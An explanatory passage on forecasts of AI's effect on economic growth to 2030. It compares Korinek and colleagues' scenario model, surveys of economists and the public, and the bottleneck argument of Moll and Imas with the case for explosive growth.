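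The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. Its authors estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the work people do, and that people used it about 10% of the time for those tasks, so AI was involved in 1.4% of all work. The 14% comes from Anthropic's own data on how people use Claude. Each scenario assumes how fast these numbers grow:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
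| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
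| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first step is close to the task-based formula. In the substantial scenario, wages are 60% of the economy, AI is involved in 12% of work, and it cuts the cost of that work by 0.45 in logarithms, or 36%. TFP therefore rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3%. GDP rises by about five points more because firms add capital as machines take over work that people used to do.

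Korinek and colleagues compare their substantial scenario with the estimates that banks and consultancies published in 2023, including Goldman's 1.5 points a year. PwC's 2017 projection for North America, a gain of 14.5% by 2030, lies between the substantial and extreme scenarios, so it would be too low only if AI advanced well beyond the substantial scenario in the next three years.

The 15% growth rate applies to a single year, when AI is spreading fastest. The model doesn't run past 2030, and much of the growth comes from AI moving into office and professional work, which is 62% of all work. Once AI had taken over most of that, growth would have to slow unless AI also moved into physical work or sped up research. The model leaves out advances in robots, and research adds very little even in the extreme scenario. Research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so research spending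 grows only as fast as GDP. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, which Korinek and colleagues call a likely lower bound.

### The capital the scenarios need

Without AI, the US economy in the model would use about $117 trillion of buildings, machines and other capital in 2030. The extreme scenario needs 56% more, or about $66 trillion, nearly all of it added in three and a half years. That is almost $19 trillion a year, more than half of everything the United States now produces. By comparison, the five largest technology investors expected to spend about $700 billion worldwide in 2026.

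By the same calculation, the substantial scenario needs about $4.6 trillion a year of extra investment and the modest one a little under $0.8 trillion. Spending on AI would therefore have to rise several times over to match even the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They argue that investors around the world can pay for AI computing equipment and companies can build it in a year or two. If capital responds much less readily, the GDP gain falls from 32% to 21% in the extreme scenario and from 8.3% to 6.4% in the substantial one.

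The scenarios have no probabilities attached and are explicitly not meant as predictions. They show what would have to happen for growth to reach 15%, so they aren't evidence that it will. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of the outside economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

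Anthropic has an interest in people believing that AI will have very large effects. The extreme scenario is the most likely to attract attention, even though it reflects poorly on AI by leaving nearly one in five office and professional workers unemployed. At the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said AI could raise US output from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026). The $44 trillion matches the extreme scenario, but the model's economy would reach $33.5 trillion without AI, so AI accounts for about $11 trillion of the $14 trillion increase.

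### What economists and the public expect

Most economists expect much less. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey.

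Every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, yet the median forecast in each was for GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Karger and colleagues compare this with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. If AI accounts for the whole difference, it adds 0.5 to 0.8 points a year. That is higher than the Congressional Budget Office's estimate and a third to about half of Goldman's 1.5 points, which was for labour productivity.

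The survey also covered a scenario in which AI progressed so rapidly that it surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. Growth could then reach levels not seen since World War II, according to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026). Experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive, so an economist who forecasts modest growth may expect AI to advance just as quickly as one who forecasts a boom.

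The public is more optimistic when asked about AI's abilities than when asked about growth directly. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, and ran each person's answers through their model. The median result was an economy 8.6% larger than it would be without AI, which Anthropic rounds up to 10% on its web page. This is about the same as in the substantial scenario. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on a task suited to it.

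### Why better AI may not bring much faster growth

Moll and Imas were responding to forecasts far above anything the consultancies have published. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that 30% or more was possible in the coming decade. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% in advanced economies is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline.

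That baseline is still higher than most of the consultancies' projections. If growth without AI is 2%, AI would add two to three points a year, while PwC's projections imply about one. Moll and Imas reject the AI companies' forecasts, but if their baseline is right, most of the consultancies' projections are too low.

They argue that AI speeds up only some of the work needed to produce things, and that the remaining work limits total output. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who can switch between two kinds of tasks. Forty do tasks that AI can do and 60 do tasks that it can't, and every product needs both kinds of work in the same proportions.

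| AI speeds up its tasks by | Workers needed to produce the original output | Output with all 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 + 60 = 100 | 100 |
| 2 times | 20 + 60 = 80 | 125 |
| 10 times | 4 + 60 = 64 | 156 |
| 100 times | 0.4 + 60 = 60.4 | 166 |
| Without limit | 0 + 60 = 60 | 167 |

Making AI ten times as fast raises output by 56%, but another tenfold speedup adds only 6%, because by then AI's tasks need only 4 of every 64 workers. Spending also shifts towards whatever is hard to improve. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, notes that farming has become so productive, and so small a part of the economy, that doubling its productivity again would barely affect GDP.

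The example also shows why speed matters. If output rose by 67% over five years, AI would add almost 11 percentage points to annual growth. If the same rise took 15 years, AI would add about 3.5 points a year, which is closer to Moll and Imas's baseline. The gain would also be smaller if some workers couldn't switch jobs, and if none of the 40 could, output wouldn't rise at all. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), which summarises Jones's essay, there are strong reasons to expect only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two.

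Anthropic's model also includes bottlenecks, but they limit growth less. When AI makes contract reviews cheaper, firms order more of them, so about half of the saved labour goes into extra reviews. The model reaches 15% growth by assuming that AI spreads across a large part of the economy in under four years.

### The argument that AI can overcome bottlenecks

People who expect explosive growth argue that AI could remove the shortage of workers that normally limits growth. In an ordinary economy, firms can use extra output to buy more machines but not to create more workers, so each additional machine adds less. If AI can do workers' jobs, firms can increase machines and labor together and use the extra output to buy still more AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to this argument, including regulation and bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They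 concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident in it.

A later model from Epoch AI, a research group, suggests that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, even with bottlenecks. But according to Cunningham, the model also implies that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion. That is more than 60 times what the five largest technology investors spent on all their equipment and buildings that year. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said he doesn't expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

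Some historical evidence supports the optimists. Tamay Besiroglu argues in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that growth today is much faster than it was before the Industrial Revolution, so another acceleration wouldn't be unprecedented. He also notes that many countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. But those countries could copy existing factories and methods, while the United States would have to invent most of what it needs before building it.

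### What each side expects to see

How much work people do with AI is a more useful measure for settling the disagreement than improvements in AI models, which both sides already expect. On the curves Korinek and colleagues use, AI would be involved in about 2% of all work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Korinek as saying that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities and use are growing. Other economic shocks could still hide the early effects on GDP.

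If AI takes over a large share of office work, the work it can't do becomes scarcer, so pay for workers such as electricians and nursing assistants should also rise much faster than pay for office workers. In the extreme scenario, wages outside office and professional jobs are 34% higher by 2030 than they would have been without AI, compared with only 1% higher in the modest scenario.

If AI spending levelled off near its 2026 rate, that would also count strongly against rapid growth, because even the substantial scenario would require trillions of dollars a year in additional capital.

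The optimists expect AI to shorten the whole path from an idea to a product, including testing, approval and construction, while Moll and Imas expect long and variable delays before AI-driven discoveries reach the market. If AI keeps producing major scientific results but new drugs, power plants and houses take as long and cost as much as before, the bottleneck argument will look much stronger.
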